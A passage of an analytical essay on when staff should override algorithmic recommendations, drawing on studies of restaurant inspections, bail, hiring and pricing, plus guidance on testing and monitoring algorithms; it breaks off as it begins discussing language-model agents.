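| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
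| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Sophisticated algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of these | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant when only they had ranked it highly as when only an algorithm had. The two algorithms did about equally well, but the pilot was too small to rule out that either was better by nearly 4 violations per restaurant.

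These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the overrides reduced the number of violations found. Across the 228 visits to restaurants that only one method had ranked highly, inspectors found about 8.0 violations per visit. If they had visited all three groups at the same rate, they would have found about 8.8. If they had visited only the algorithms' choices, they would have found about 11.8. Most of the possible gain would therefore have come from dropping the inspectors' own choices from the list, which the city had not asked anyone to do.

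This estimate assumes that the restaurants that inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited. If inspectors skipped some of the algorithms' choices because they knew them to be clean, the real gain would be smaller. The draft found no sign that inspectors had visited mainly the restaurants at the top of the algorithms' rankings, but nobody knows what they would have found in the ones they skipped.

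Inspectors usually said they departed from the list because it ignored distance, but an unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking was often closer than the one they went to next. They also did not do significantly better at reaching restaurants that were overdue, had serious violations or were popular. Glaeser and colleagues found weak evidence that inspectors were following rules of thumb. For instance, inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants, and the restaurants that only they ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

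These checks did not cover fairness. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), notes that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. The violation counts would not show whether an inspector objected to this or simply preferred the old routine. There is no evidence that inspectors objected, but the 2019 draft says the results do not imply that the inspectors were making poor decisions. The published article says that they overrode the algorithms partly to serve other goals, without improving outcomes.

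Boston kept experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years and then went back to its old system. Other cities also leave the choice to inspectors, and all 55 departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave them considerable authority. In the 2022 draft, which covers 29 departments, managers most often explained this by saying that inspectors know the businesses. One pointed out that once the baseball season starts, restaurants near a stadium get busier and so are more likely to neglect hygiene. That knowledge is useful, but a department could also add the baseball calendar to the algorithm's data. Two departments gave a reason unrelated to accuracy, saying that freedom to choose helps to prevent burnout.

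### Judges, recruiters and shop managers

Bail decisions offer a cleaner test because the law gives judges a narrow aim, which is to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

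A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she ranks defendants by risk just as well. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta M_j=M_j-M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with those at lowest risk. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

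Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. When a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the behavior of those released was therefore a good indication of how the whole group would have behaved, and Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the pattern across judges.

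On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same 90% and 10%.

Recruiters seem to make similar mistakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. Half the workers left within about three months, so the firms valued people who stayed. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed just over 25% longer.

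Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers hired against the test's ratings. They counted the pairs of applicants in which the lower-rated one was hired and the higher-rated one was not, then divided by the largest possible number of such pairs to get an exception rate. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs. Hiring five yellows would create 50 such pairs, the maximum, because each would be hired ahead of ten greens. Hiring four greens and one yellow would leave six greens without a job, which makes 6 pairs and an exception rate of 12%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

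A manager may make many exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations because she is a good judge of people or because she is biased, and the number of exceptions alone doesn't show which. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, whereas their hires would have stayed longer if good judgement were the only reason for the exceptions. In firms that also recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher productivity, so these managers were probably not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

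However, Hoffman and colleagues did not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. They compared managers at the same location and adjusted for differences between groups of applicants, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The pattern also does not show that every exception was a mistake.

In a pilot at the fashion retailer Zara, managers who followed an algorithm's advice on clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%. When the company extended the system worldwide, managers ignored the advice, sometimes more than half the time, and usually cut prices further than it recommended. Revenue was lower for managers who overrode the advice more often, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, a business school's summary of research by Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca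 and Felipe Caro. Managers with unusually hard-to-sell stock might both override more and bring in less, so this comparison alone does not show how much revenue the overrides cost.

Some evidence supports human judgement. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more. But they also cite a study in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat. People helped by an algorithm can do better than either people or algorithms alone, but they did so in only 16 of the 53 articles in a review cited by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*.

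### Why some people's overrides are better

The successful judges in the bail study seem to have made better use of private information, meaning facts the algorithm did not have. Their reports might mention that a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. Successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, so they did not differ much in how they used those data.

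Angelova and colleagues tested the explanation by building a new algorithm that imitated each group's decisions using only the original algorithm's data. The successful judges did better than their imitation, so the other information they used must have helped. The unsuccessful judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that their extra information mostly added noise. In a survey, the unsuccessful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail.

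Irrelevant events also influenced the unsuccessful judges. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the other defendants. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Successful judges did not react this way.

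Private information may also matter in medicine. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, as summarised by Angelova and colleagues, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the case.

Even well-informed people might override an algorithm because they have a different goal. Zara's managers received weekly reports on their stock and tried to clear it quickly, while the algorithm maximised revenue over the whole sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At €30 it would sell them all this week for €3,000. At €50 it would sell 40 this week, and at €35 another 45 next week, for a total of €3,575 with 15 coats left over. A manager who watches the stock report will prefer to charge €30, even if she believes the algorithm's forecast. Explaining the forecast would not help much, but changing the report might.

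A recommendation can also change how risky a decision is for the person who makes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations making some decisions less risky for judges, presumably because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice expects less blame if it goes wrong. She may therefore follow the advice without having learned anything from it, so a low override rate does not prove that people trust an algorithm or that it is right.

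People who override an algorithm often get poor feedback. An inspector who skips a restaurant doesn't find out what was in its kitchen, and a judge who jails a defendant doesn't find out whether the defendant would have come to court. Both can go on believing in a bad rule of thumb for years. After Zara gave its managers clearer feedback on the revenue they earned, those who had overridden the algorithm most began to follow it more. IESE Insight reports this as an improvement, but it is one only if the algorithm's advice is better than the managers' own choices.

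Workload also affects how often people depart from the algorithm. Most of Zara's managers were more likely to do so when they had many recommendations to check. In Boston, the lists contained 1,042 restaurants and inspectors reached only 361, so unless they kept strictly to the order, they had to choose which ones to visit. A shorter list would have given them less reason to fall back on their old habits.

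### The theory of who should decide

Economists have long studied when an employer should let an employee decide. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt one of their models to an employee who works alongside an AI. The AI identifies the best option for the firm with probability $E$, and that option is worth $B$. The employee identifies her own favourite option with probability $e$, which depends on her effort. Her favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to the firm, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. If only one of them finds an option, the firm uses that one. If both do, whoever has authority chooses. The firm can therefore expect

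$$\text{employee decides: } e\alpha B+(1-e)EB$$

$$\text{AI decides: } EB+(1-E)e\alpha B$$

For the same effort $e$, the firm gets at least as much when the AI has authority, because when both find an option the firm gets the AI's choice, which is at least as good for it. In this model, the only reason to give an employee authority is that it makes her work harder. If the AI usually decides, her effort is often wasted, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

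Suppose a buyer is choosing a supplier. The best supplier is worth 100 to the firm, her favourite is worth 90, and the AI finds the best one 60% of the time. Her favourite is worth 0.8 to her, the AI's choice is worth half as much, and effort costs her $e^2/2$. She then chooses an $e$ of 0.56 if she has authority and 0.32 if the AI does. The firm can expect 76.8 when she decides and 71.5 when the AI decides, so it should let her decide. If her favourite were worth only 60 to the firm, the figures would be 60.0 and 67.7, and the AI should decide. (A simplified formula in the paper implies that the AI should always decide when effort costs take this form, but it has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

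A firm can do worse with a mediocre AI than with none. Without an AI, the buyer in the first case would choose an $e$ of 0.8 and the firm could expect 72. With an AI that finds the best supplier 30% of the time, she works less and the firm can expect only 70.8, even though she still has authority. Athey and colleagues find conditions in which a firm gains by making its AI less reliable or biasing it against the employee's wishes, so that she relies on it less.

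This model explains laziness and conflicting aims better than it explains honest mistakes. The employee in the model never wrongly believes she has found a good option, but many of the judges in the bail study seem to have made a similar mistake.

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) asks when an organisation should pass a decision to someone who knows more but has different preferences. For example, a child-protection agency may want to investigate a report if the risk to the child is above 20%, while its social worker, who has to do the investigating, would investigate only above 40%. The algorithm might estimate the risk at 30%, and the social worker then learns something that raises or lowers that estimate.

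| Risk after good or bad news | The agency would investigate | The social worker would investigate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | Only after bad news | Only after bad news | Social worker |
| 25% or 35% | In both cases | In neither case | Agency |
| 25% or 50% | In both cases | Only after bad news | Agency |

Xu proves that delegating is strictly better for the organisation only in situations like the first row, where it would make the same choice as the employee if it had the employee's information. In symbols, if $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the risk after good and bad news, and $\bar\mu_P$ and $\bar\mu_A$ are the levels at which the organisation and the employee would act, then

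$$\mu_0<\min(\bar\mu_P,\bar\mu_A)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(\bar\mu_P,\bar\mu_A)<\mu_1$$

Overriding the algorithm improves a decision only when the employee's information is strong enough to outweigh the algorithm's conflicting output. Always requiring a person to make the final decision would therefore make some decisions worse.

Better information can make an employee a worse choice to override the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm estimates a risk of 45%. If the social worker's information can move the estimate only to 42% or 48%, she investigates either way, as the agency wants. If better information can move it to 35% or 55%, she drops the case at 35%, even though the agency would have investigated it.

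Xu's model assumes that the organisation knows both the employee's preferences and how good her information is. Real organisations rarely do, so they need records of what happens after overrides.

### Choosing a rule for overrides

Full automation makes most sense when staff have little information that the algorithm lacks and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, a theoretical paper, predicts that firms will centralise decisions as automation becomes more available, but the inspection departments have left the choice to their inspectors. In the bail study, automating release decisions would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have removed the judges who outperformed the algorithm. An organisation that automates a decision still needs someone to notice goals that the algorithm leaves out.

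Another option is to let staff override the algorithm if they record a reason. A health department could offer inspectors a short list of reasons, such as distance, a recent complaint or a change of owner, with space for anything else. After a few months, it could compare the results of the visits inspectors chose for each reason with the results of visits the algorithm recommended. If restaurants near the stadium turned out to be unusually dirty, the department could add the baseball calendar to the data. If seafood restaurants were not unusually dirty, it could tell the inspectors. To find out what the restaurants that inspectors skipped were like, it would have to send inspectors to a random sample of them.

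The override studies do not test whether requiring a reason improves decisions. Under a related rule in the bail study's city, the officers who prepared the judges' reports could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, while judges, who needed no approval, departed from the algorithm in 18%. The two jobs are too different for this to show that requiring approval reduces overrides. Nearly all the overrides the officers recommended were for detention, so requiring approval does not guarantee a balance between detention and release.

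Letting only the best staff override the algorithm requires a lot of data to identify them. The judges averaged about 610 cases each and released about 500 of those defendants. If roughly 16% of the released defendants missed court or were arrested again, chance alone could easily move a judge's rate by 3 percentage points in either direction. That is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimated that about 10% of judges outperform the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show which ones. A manager whose staff make 50 overrides a year each would find it even harder to identify the best. Teaching everyone to look at the facts that successful judges use may be more practical, though nobody has shown that it works.

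Differences between staff can also be unfair. Albright found that judges varied in how closely they followed lenient recommendations, and that these recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. An organisation should check both whether overrides reduce errors and who benefits from them.

A manager can assess overrides more easily by type of case than by person, because she can pool everyone's overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports of child maltreatment with a risk score above certain thresholds automatically go forward for investigation, and a social worker decides the rest. As Xu's model suggests, this leaves the social worker with the cases in which her information is more likely to change which decision the agency would want.

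An organisation can also limit an algorithm's advice to cases where staff need it. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed to influence decisions only when people were unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. Experienced staff may be overconfident, so the same design might work less well for Boston's inspectors.

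An override that would do more harm if wrong can justify a stricter rule. In the heart-attack example, a hospital could let any doctor add a test but require a second opinion before anyone cancels one.

Capping overrides is useful when staff know which of their objections are strongest. Hoffman and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that a cap is the best policy under certain conditions. If the staff who reversed 200 decisions could reverse only 20, and the algorithm was wrong in 15 of the 20 they felt surest about, they would correct 15 errors and introduce 5. Total errors would then fall from 100 to 90 instead of rising to 240. If their confidence were unrelated to their accuracy, the algorithm would be wrong in only about 3 of the 20, and total errors would rise to 114, still far fewer than with unlimited overrides.

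## Testing the algorithm before use and checking it afterwards

Managers usually judge from past data whether an algorithm's advice is worth following. In a back-test, the developer sets aside part of the historical data, trains the algorithm on the rest, and compares its predictions for the unseen cases with what happened. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that a function fitted as closely as possible to one data set also fits that data set's chance patterns, so it predicts new cases badly. A back-test catches this fault, but passing it does not show that decisions will improve. The test leaves out cases whose outcomes nobody recorded and goals nobody entered, and nobody has yet acted on the predictions.

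### Outcomes that past decisions hid

A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if he would miss a hearing when free and 0 if he would attend, and let $Z$ be 1 if the judge released him and 0 if she jailed him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses what ends up in the data as

$$Y=ZY^*$$

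For everyone in jail, $Y$ is 0 whatever $Y^*$ is, so a zero can mean that a person is reliable or that they had no chance to miss court. This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes can be observed only in cases where past decisions allowed it. Employers have the same problem because they see how well people work only if they hire them.

Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 miss a hearing. An algorithm would also release 80, keeping 70 of the judge's choices, including 7 who missed a hearing, and adding 10 people whom the judge jailed. Between 7 and 17 of the algorithm's 80 could miss a hearing. If the added defendants behave like released defendants with similar records, perhaps 1 of the 10 would miss a hearing, for a total of 8, compared with the judge's 12. But if the judge jailed them because of something she noticed in court, 6 might miss a hearing,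 bringing the algorithm's total to 13.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded facts leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. When the decision-maker knew more than the data show, the 2026 paper derives a range of possible results. To get a single figure, it has to assume that release was unrelated to behaviour among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that everyone had some chance of release.

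### How lenient judges help

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues, used differences between judges to get round part of the problem. Cases there are assigned effectively at random among judges working the same courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. An analyst can start with the people a lenient judge released, use the algorithm to pick the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compare missed hearings with the stricter judge's.

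| Who decides | Released | Jailed | Missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm picks ten more to jail | 80 | 20 | 12 |

The strict judge jails 10 more people than the lenient one and prevents 3 missed hearings. Jailing the 10 people the algorithm chose instead would prevent 6. The outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 90 people from whom the algorithm chose.

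In the New York data, choosing the additional detainees by predicted risk would have achieved the stricter judges' reduction while jailing 48.2% as many extra people. Jailing the same number of extra people, chosen this way, would have made the reduction 75.8% larger. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

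The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to focus on in bail decisions. The algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed, so the simulation has to estimate how they would have behaved.

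The comparison between judges avoids that estimate but tests less. In it, the algorithm never releases anyone whom the lenient judges jailed. It also doesn't test the algorithm alone, because the lenient judge has already jailed ten people, perhaps using facts the algorithm lacks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method, known as contraction, a heuristic and proposes a formal analysis that treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects who goes free but doesn't otherwise affect how they behave.

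### Goals missing from the comparison

Suppose the algorithm reduces missed hearings but releases more people who go on to commit violence. A judge would then look like a poor forecaster of missed hearings when she had been trying to prevent violence. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of concluding that an algorithm is better than people because it does better on one outcome, when the people were also pursuing others.

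They checked for it by testing the same algorithm on other outcomes judges might value. Although it was trained only to predict failure to appear, it also did better than judges on re-arrests, violence and serious violence. In simulations, it could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that checking several aims like this is not yet standard practice. Such checks are also limited to aims recorded in the data, which don't include, for example, the benefit of releasing a woman because nobody else can look after her children.

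In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) asked whether any set of preferences, combined with any private information, could justify a judge's decisions.

Suppose the most lenient judges release 95 of 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and 10 of the 95 miss a hearing. Even if the other 5 would all have missed one, no more than 15 in 100 of this group would do so. A stricter judge gets a similar 100, releases 80 and sees 8 of them miss a hearing. The share of the 20 she jailed who would have missed one is therefore at most

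$$\frac{10+5-8}{20}=35\%$$

If half the people the judge released from a high-risk group missed a hearing, she could have jailed some of them instead of the 20 low-risk people and had fewer missed hearings with the same number in jail. This is true even if she had private information, because at most 35% of the 20 would have missed a hearing however she chose them.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied this kind of test to the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes, typically by responding too little to differences in risk. This is a minimum, so the other judges may have made such mistakes too. The test also assumes that the analyst knows which characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several possibilities, including race alone, race with age, and race with the seriousness of the charge. If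 judges were also more lenient towards single parents, and single parents were more likely to miss court, the test could misclassify that preference as an error.

Child protection is harder to evaluate than bail because the available outcome captures less of what the agency is trying to achieve. Workers on child-abuse hotlines decide which reports to investigate, and some agencies give them algorithms that predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. But a social worker's visit can protect a child who never needs to leave, and may be the reason no removal followed. In an evaluation that counts only removals, such a visit looks like a mistake. If nobody investigates a report, the agency cannot see what an investigation would have led to.

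De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found cases that hotline workers treated as high-risk but that models trained on removals did not. They propose training an algorithm on the workers' decisions where the workers appear to agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. This approach correctly identified more of the missed cases. But it depends on the workers being right when they agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people can also agree because they share a bias.

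Even a perfect solution to both problems wouldn't show how the bail algorithm would affect real courts, because the judges in the data had never seen its scores. Rambachan and Ludwig describe full compliance with such a tool as a thought exercise, since judges would still make the final decisions and could override it. The New York cases also date from 2008 to 2013, and in 2019 the state significantly changed the rules for when judges can set bail.

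### Boston's 40% was a projection

Boston's contest organisers tested the entries on inspections from a six-week period after the contestants had submitted their algorithms. This is better than testing on old records because nobody could have tuned an algorithm to the results. Inspectors made 364 visits in that period and found violations with a weighted total of 3,604, or 9.9 per visit. Glaeser and colleagues projected that if the winning algorithm had chosen the 364 restaurants, inspectors would have found a weighted total of 5,406, or 14.9 per visit. They also projected that inspectors using the algorithm could have matched the original total with 219 visits, about 40% fewer. The runner-up's projected figures were 4,756 for the weighted total and 249 for the visits.

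The 2016 article reports the 40% as achieved, but no inspector had followed the algorithm's ranking in those six weeks. Glaeser and colleagues do not describe the calculation in detail, but the winner's 364 restaurants must include some that inspectors did not visit, and nobody knows the conditions in those kitchens. Selective labels therefore affect Boston's figures too. If inspectors skipped some restaurants because they knew they were well run, the projection would be too high.

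Choosing the algorithm with the best score also makes its projected gain somewhat too optimistic. The organisers scored 36 final algorithms from 23 competitors on the same 364 visits, and the best of 36 scores is usually partly due to luck. The winner's projected gain was 50% and the runner-up's was 32%, and this large gap is a reason not to rely on either exact figure.

The city could have made a more modest claim, without guessing outcomes, by applying the bail study's idea to the restaurants its inspectors visited. Suppose it had sorted those 364 restaurants by the algorithm's score and found that the top half had 70% of the weighted violations. This would show that the ranking distinguishes dirtier from cleaner kitchens among those inspected, but not how many violations the uninspected restaurants had.

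Glaeser and colleagues described their figures as estimates and were already running a field experiment. In the pilot that followed, inspectors overrode the algorithms so often that decisions did not improve.

### How much the reviews helped

Boston's organisers built on a 2013 study of Seattle by Kang and colleagues, who had used Yelp reviews to tell restaurants with severe violations from those with none, with more than 82% accuracy. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, reanalysed the Seattle data and traced much of this accuracy to the choice of cases. The earlier study had kept 612 inspections with extremely good or bad results, out of about 13,000.

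A sample like that makes a method look much more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a method flags 80% of filthy kitchens and 20% of clean ones. If half the kitchens in the sample are filthy, 80% of the flagged ones will be filthy. If only 5% of the city's kitchens are filthy, the figure drops to 17%. Many real kitchens also fall between filthy and spotless, which makes them harder to tell apart.

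When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections and predicted the full score, reviews were less informative than a restaurant's inspection history and did not significantly improve predictions that already used that history. Boston is a different city with different inspectors, so this doesn't prove that reviews were useless there. But in Boston's pilot, a simple average of past violations did about as well as the model that also used Yelp data. A developer who follows the 2016 article's advice to add wide and diverse data therefore needs to compare the algorithm with and without the new source.

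Reviews may reveal some kinds of violation better than others. In *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas compared Yelp reviews with New York City inspection records and found that reviews were informative about aspects of hygiene that diners experience directly, but gave limited information about the rest. According to *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, diners can detect pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature, but cannot detect many of the less visible problems that inspectors routinely check for.

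This suggests that an algorithm could look successful while making inspections less useful. If it relied heavily on reviews, it would tend to send inspectors to problems customers already complain about, and the violation count might rise while hidden hazards got less attention. A health department can check for this by reporting results separately for each type of violation.

Restaurants also respond to reviews. Farronato and Zervas found that restaurants that were more visible on review platforms committed fewer of the kinds of violations that reviews reveal. The link between reviews and hygiene can therefore change as owners learn what customers notice. An algorithm trained on older reviews would then need retraining.

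### When the conditions change

The Netflix Prize is also usually told as a story about changing conditions, but Netflix's own account differs from the 2016 article's. In 2006 the company offered a million dollars for an algorithm that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Its system's typical error was about 0.95 stars on a five-star scale, so contestants had to get below about 0.86, which a team did in 2009.

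Netflix had not put the full winning entry from its contest into service, according to a 2012 post on the company's technology blog by two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico. It had tested some of the new methods on past data, and the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then its priorities for personalisation had also changed, partly because of streaming. Netflix did use two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, after adapting them to handle billions of ratings instead of the contest's 100 million. Luca and colleagues give a different account, writing that the winning algorithm worked well for DVDs by post but much less well for streaming.

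So the prize is poor evidence that an algorithm failed when conditions changed, because Netflix never ran the winner on either service. The task did change, though, as the engineers describe. A customer ordering a DVD was choosing something to watch days later, and might rate it afterwards. A streaming customer wants something to watch now, can try several films in a few minutes, and shows whether she likes them by stopping or continuing. More accurate predictions of star ratings are therefore less useful for streaming. Even for DVDs, a better prediction was useful only if it changed which films Netflix recommended, and the contest did not measure that.

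The causes of Zillow's losses are only partly known. The American property website began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell within months. To make an offer, it had to forecast the home's later sale price, which is harder than estimating its current value. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for.

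Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. A few weeks earlier, Zillow had paused new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations and too few workers. Investors who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's figures to buy more homes. If that is true, the losses came partly from the managers' decisions and not only from the algorithm's forecasts.

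Commentators have suggested a further cause, which is that owners know more about their homes than a distant buyer does. Suppose the buyer's estimates are right on average, with half of them $10,000 too high and half $10,000 too low. If 30% of the owners with high offers accept and 10% of those with low offers do, the buyer overpays by an average of

$$\frac{0.3\times 10{,}000-0.1\times 10{,}000}{0.3+0.1}=\$5{,}000$$

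A back-test on all home sales would not reveal this loss, because the buyer pays only for errors in the offers that owners accept. Any such business could plausibly lose money this way, but the public figures don't show how much of Zillow's loss this explains.

### Moving from past data to routine use

A health department that wants to avoid these mistakes can add risk gradually. In its back-test, it should train the algorithm on older inspections and test it on the most recent ones. If it divides the data at random instead, the algorithm can learn from inspections that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict. The department should also test a simple rule, such as ranking restaurants by past violations. If the algorithm does no better than the rule, the department can stop there and use the rule. For restaurants with no recorded result, it should work out the best and worst possible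 outcomes, as in the example of the ten jailed defendants.

The next step is a silent run, in which the algorithm scores restaurants on live data but nobody sees or uses the scores. This exposes practical faults that old data can hide. For example, reviews may arrive two weeks late, or restaurants may lose their history when they change names. Clerks may update a restaurant's licence status only after it fails an inspection, so a status that predicted violations well in the back-test would be useless beforehand. Inspecting a few randomly chosen restaurants during this period would provide outcomes that don't depend on where inspectors usually go.

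But a silent run can't show how people will respond. A company that buys homes could record the offers it would have made and compare them with later sale prices, but it wouldn't learn which owners would have accepted.

To find that out, an organisation needs a randomised trial of the whole procedure, including overrides. The department could assign each inspector's weeks at random to the algorithm's list or the usual method. To measure the effect of introducing the list, it should compare all the weeks assigned to each, even those in which the inspector ignored the list. Counting only the weeks in which inspectors followed the list wouldn't measure that effect, and they might follow it mainly when it looked sensible. It would also help if inspectors didn't know which restaurants the algorithm had flagged, since they may search those kitchens harder.

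The trial has to be large enough to detect a worthwhile difference. A common rule of thumb for the number of visits needed under each method is

$$n\approx\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of violations per visit and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that matters. With that many visits, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If $\sigma$ is 12 and the department cares about a difference of 3 violations, it needs 256 visits under each method. At the rate of Boston's test period, 512 visits would take between eight and nine weeks. Visits by the same inspector tend to have similar results, so assigning whole weeks would require a longer trial. Detecting a change in food poisoning, which is rare and often goes unreported, would take far longer still.

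That is one reason to keep monitoring after the trial. The department can track reports of food poisoning, visits to each neighbourhood, complaints from owners and inspectors' travel time, even if the algorithm's objective includes none of them. Before the launch, the department should write down what it expects for each, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

It should also continue to choose some visits at random. If inspectors go only where the algorithm sends them, the department will never find out about dirty restaurants with low scores, and the next version of the algorithm will learn from a record that its predecessor helped to select. Suppose that of 100 visits a month, the algorithm chooses 80 and chance chooses 20. If $\sigma$ is still 12, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

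$$12\sqrt{\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{20}}=3$$

An algorithm that normally finds 5 more violations per visit than random selection could easily seem to find 1 more or 9 more in a single month. After four months, the standard error falls to 1.5, so an average advantage below 2 would be a good reason to investigate.

The department should decide in advance how it will respond to bad monthly results. If it reviewed the algorithm whenever a monthly result fell two standard errors below normal, it would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads someone to check the data and perhaps revise the objective. The department might switch the algorithm off only after four bad months in a row, or after one serious event, such as an outbreak at a restaurant that the algorithm had repeatedly ranked near the bottom. The rule should name someone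 with the authority to stop the algorithm, preferably not the person who championed it.

The longer an organisation waits for results, the more harm it can do before its rule for stopping takes effect. A restaurant inspector knows what is in a kitchen the same day. A company that buys 100 homes a week and sells each after 20 weeks will own 2,000 before its first sale shows whether it paid too much. If it overpaid by $10,000 on each, it has lost $20 million. It should start with far fewer purchases than it could afford and watch for earlier signs, such as falling prices for similar homes nearby. Some organisations can also stop more easily than others. Boston could go back to its old way of choosing which restaurants to inspect, but Zillow still had thousands of homes to sell when it stopped buying.

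## Instructing language-model agents

A language-model agent is a system built on a large language model that takes instructions in words and carries out actions, such as searching the web, sending emails or placing orders. A manager who uses one writes a request instead of a formula. The claim by Luca and colleagues that algorithms are extremely literal applies less to these agents, because a language model can often infer what a request leaves out. Someone who asks for a headline that will get clicks doesn't normally have to add that it should be in the article's language and not libel anyone. The model can infer this because it learned from a large amount of human writing, including many requests and people's replies.

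Inferring what someone wants is different from doing it. Developers typically train models to produce high-scoring responses, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In simplified form, they look for the settings $\theta$ that maximise

$$E\left[R(x,y)\right],\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

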